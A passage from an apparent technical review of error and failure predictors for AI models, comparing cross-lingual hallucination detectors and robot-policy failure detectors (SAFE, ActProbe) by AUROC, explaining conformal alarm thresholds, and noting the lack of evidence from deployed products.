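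The output features here went through the same training as the internal ones, which makes the comparison fairer than one with raw confidence. Averaged over the six models and both directions of transfer, the published AUROCs are:

| Features | Same language | New language | Same Arabic dataset | New Arabic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
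| Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

In *CrossHallu*, hidden states were the best single feature group within a language but the worst in a new language. Their AUROC fell by about 0.15, more than twice the drop for either other group. The paper concludes that hidden states are the most transferable group, but its detailed results support this only for transfer between datasets.

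One model, Silma, accounts for part of the fall. Its hidden-state predictors did worse than chance in a new language, with AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.43, so the patterns they had learned were misleading there. Without Silma, hidden-state and attention predictors scored about the same in a new language, at 0.59 and 0.60, but the hidden-state scores had still fallen further.

Arabic answers tend to have lower token probabilities than English ones, so *CrossHallu* rescaled the predictors' features separately for each language, using the distribution of the test answers. This needs no labels, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language before the predictor can score any of them.

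The results for a new dataset are less certain than the averages suggest. The models got most HalluScore questions wrong. Based on the published scores, only about nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test-set answers were correct, too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

### Warning of failure while a robot acts

A robot's errors develop over time, so an error predictor has to update its score as the robot moves. *SAFE* (2025) applies this idea to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". At each decision, the model outputs either one movement or a sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the model plans again. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

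The detector works as follows:

1. At each decision t, record the hidden states in the model's last layer and combine them into a single vector eₜ, for example by averaging.
2. Pass eₜ through a small network g, and use the sigmoid function σ to turn the result into a number between 0 and 1.
3. Add this number to those from earlier decisions to get the failure score:

   sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

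If the first three numbers are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 1.0. Training pushes the score towards 0 in successful attempts and towards t in failed ones. Each attempt has only one label, success or failure, so a robot's normal movements before it drops an object also count as examples of failure.

This version is called SAFE-MLP. Another, SAFE-LSTM, replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier decisions and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

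### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from past successes so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate α.

The simplest version takes the highest score from each of n successful attempts and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 successes and α = 0.1, it is the 18th score. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. Only the top two places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/20, or 10%.

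SAFE-MLP's running total can only rise, so a long successful attempt could eventually cross a fixed threshold. *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that changes with time,

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at time t and hₜ is a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that the entire score curve of a new successful attempt stays below the threshold with probability 1 − α.

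The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector catches any failures. When failures are rare, most alarms can still be false. For example, the robot policy π₀ succeeded in 85% of its attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. If α is 0.15, up to about 13 of the 85 successes expected in 100 attempts could set off an alarm. A detector that caught 10 of the 15 failures could therefore give more false alarms than true ones.

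The guarantee also depends on new attempts resembling those used to set the threshold, and attempts at a new task may not. When *SAFE* set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, the false-alarm rate stayed near the chosen rate in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three. None of the competing detectors kept to the chosen rate in every setting either.

### SAFE on familiar and new tasks

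*SAFE* tested the detectors on four combinations of a policy and a simulated environment, each with some tasks left out of training. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely action token | Output probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Variation among 10 sampled actions | Actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| STAC-Single | Changes between successive action chunks | 0.74 | 0.74 |
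| Nearest neighbours, by cosine distance | Internal embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Internal embeddings | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE-MLP | Internal embeddings | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row covers only two of the combinations and the STAC-Single row only three, because those methods don't apply to every policy. The nearest-neighbour method compares each embedding with stored embeddings from successful and failed attempts.

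The embedding-based detectors scored 0.03 to 0.07 lower on new tasks, while the scores of the action-based detectors barely fell. SAFE-MLP still had the highest average, but this depended heavily on the SimplerEnv environment, where it beat the nearest-neighbour method by 0.135. SimplerEnv had only one new task at a time for each of two robots. Across the other three combinations, SAFE-MLP's average lead was only about 0.01. In two of those three, a detector that compared ten sampled actions scored slightly higher than either version of SAFE, although the sampling made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

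In the LIBERO trials, the simulator stopped as soon as the robot succeeded but ran failed attempts to a time limit, so a detector could have separated successes from failures perfectly just by measuring elapsed time. To prevent this, *SAFE* cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one before scoring them.

A test on a real robot arm gave weaker results. It covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. On tasks left out of training, SAFE-MLP was the best detector, but none had an AUROC above 0.64. In the simulated LIBERO tasks, some policies' failures tended to produce similar embeddings, often because the arm moved into strange positions. The real failures were more varied, which may be why a detector trained on some tasks recognised fewer failures on others.

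### Reading only the robot's actions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, removed the internal signals altogether. Their detector uses two numbers computed from the action chunks. One is the temporal consistency error, which measures how much the policy has changed its plan. Suppose each chunk covers H time steps and the policy plans again after s steps, so that two successive chunks overlap for H − s steps. With D numbers describing each action, the error is

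TCEₜ = (1/((H − s)D)) Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖²,

where the sum runs over the overlapping steps, and a_old and a_new are the actions that the old and new chunks give for the same step. For a robot with a single joint, suppose the old plan for the next two steps was (0.2, 0.3) and the new one is (0.5, 0.3). The squared differences are 0.09 and 0, so the error is 0.045. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so for that policy the detector compares each action with the previous one.

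The other number is the action chunk magnitude, ACMₜ = ‖aₜ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the current chunk. A chunk of (0.3, 0.4) has a magnitude of 0.5. Huang and colleagues expect small, smooth movements during normal progress and oversized corrections before failures.

A small recurrent network estimates the probability of failure from these two numbers and the elapsed time. It also receives an embedding of the written task description, so it can learn, for instance, that larger movements are normal for some tasks. The system raises an alarm when the highest probability so far passes a fixed conformal threshold.

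Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE and other detectors, training all of them on 50 attempts per task. They computed AUROC from only the first quarter of each attempt, because an early warning leaves more time to act. The results for ActProbe and SAFE-MLP were:

| Policy and environment | ActProbe, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks |
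|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.589 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.615 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.710 |

On familiar tasks, each detector scored higher in two of the four comparisons. On new tasks, ActProbe scored higher in all four, by an average of 0.09, although SAFE-LSTM came within 0.01 of it on π₀.₅. From familiar to new tasks on π₀, SAFE-MLP's score fell by 0.184 and ActProbe's by 0.087.

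The policy computes its actions from its activations, so ActProbe's advantage must come either from having the information in a form that transfers better to new tasks or from its additional inputs and design. Huang and colleagues suggest that internal embeddings mix the robot's behaviour with the scene's appearance, so a small detector learns details of the training tasks.

SAFE doesn't receive the task description separately, which complicates this explanation, but the policy reads the instruction, so its embeddings may already reflect it. STAC-Single is a useful check because it only compares overlapping action chunks, without training on failures or using a description. On new tasks, it did better than SAFE-MLP, which is trained on internal embeddings, for π₀ (0.652 against 0.589) and GR00T (0.738 against 0.615), but worse for π₀.₅ (0.660 against 0.710).

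Huang and colleagues both designed ActProbe and ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable. Their AUROCs also can't be compared directly with those in *SAFE*, which cover more of each attempt. *SAFE* reports an AUROC of 0.733 for SAFE-MLP on new LIBERO tasks with π₀, for example. SAFE-MLP may need more than the first quarter of an attempt to accumulate enough evidence.

Huang and colleagues also report that ActProbe scored 12.7% better than earlier detectors on a combined measure of how accurate and how early the alarms were. But ActProbe used a fixed threshold and the earlier detectors used thresholds that varied with time, so the improvement may not come from the signals alone. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so they are better evidence about the signals.

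### From laboratory trials to deployed products

The AUROCs for SAFE and ActProbe come from scoring attempts that ran without any intervention, such as the robot stopping, going back a step or asking for help after a warning. They therefore don't measure how many tasks a person would have rescued, or how much time false alarms would have wasted. Campos and colleagues also leave it to future work to test whether their predictors can be used to decide when to run tests or call a stronger judge.

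ActProbe influenced a running system in one experiment. Huang and colleagues used it while training a simulated robot policy by reinforcement learning, and the policy reached the usual level of performance with 2.9 times fewer interactions with the environment. This is a practical benefit for training, but it does not address the safety of a robot at work. They also report that ActProbe predicted failures on new picking tasks with a real robot.

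All of these are laboratory trials, and there is much less evidence from products. Campos and colleagues state that developers already deploy probes on hidden states as first-stage monitors, citing a paper on production probes for Google's Gemini models and another on detecting high-stakes interactions. High-stakes interactions are those where a mistake would matter, whether or not the model has made one. Because Campos and colleagues give no error rates for deployed monitors, their statement suggests that running probes in a product is practical but doesn't establish that error predictors remain accurate there. Establishing that would require measuring the share of errors caught and the number of false alarms on ordinary users' requests, and repeating the measurements as those requests change.
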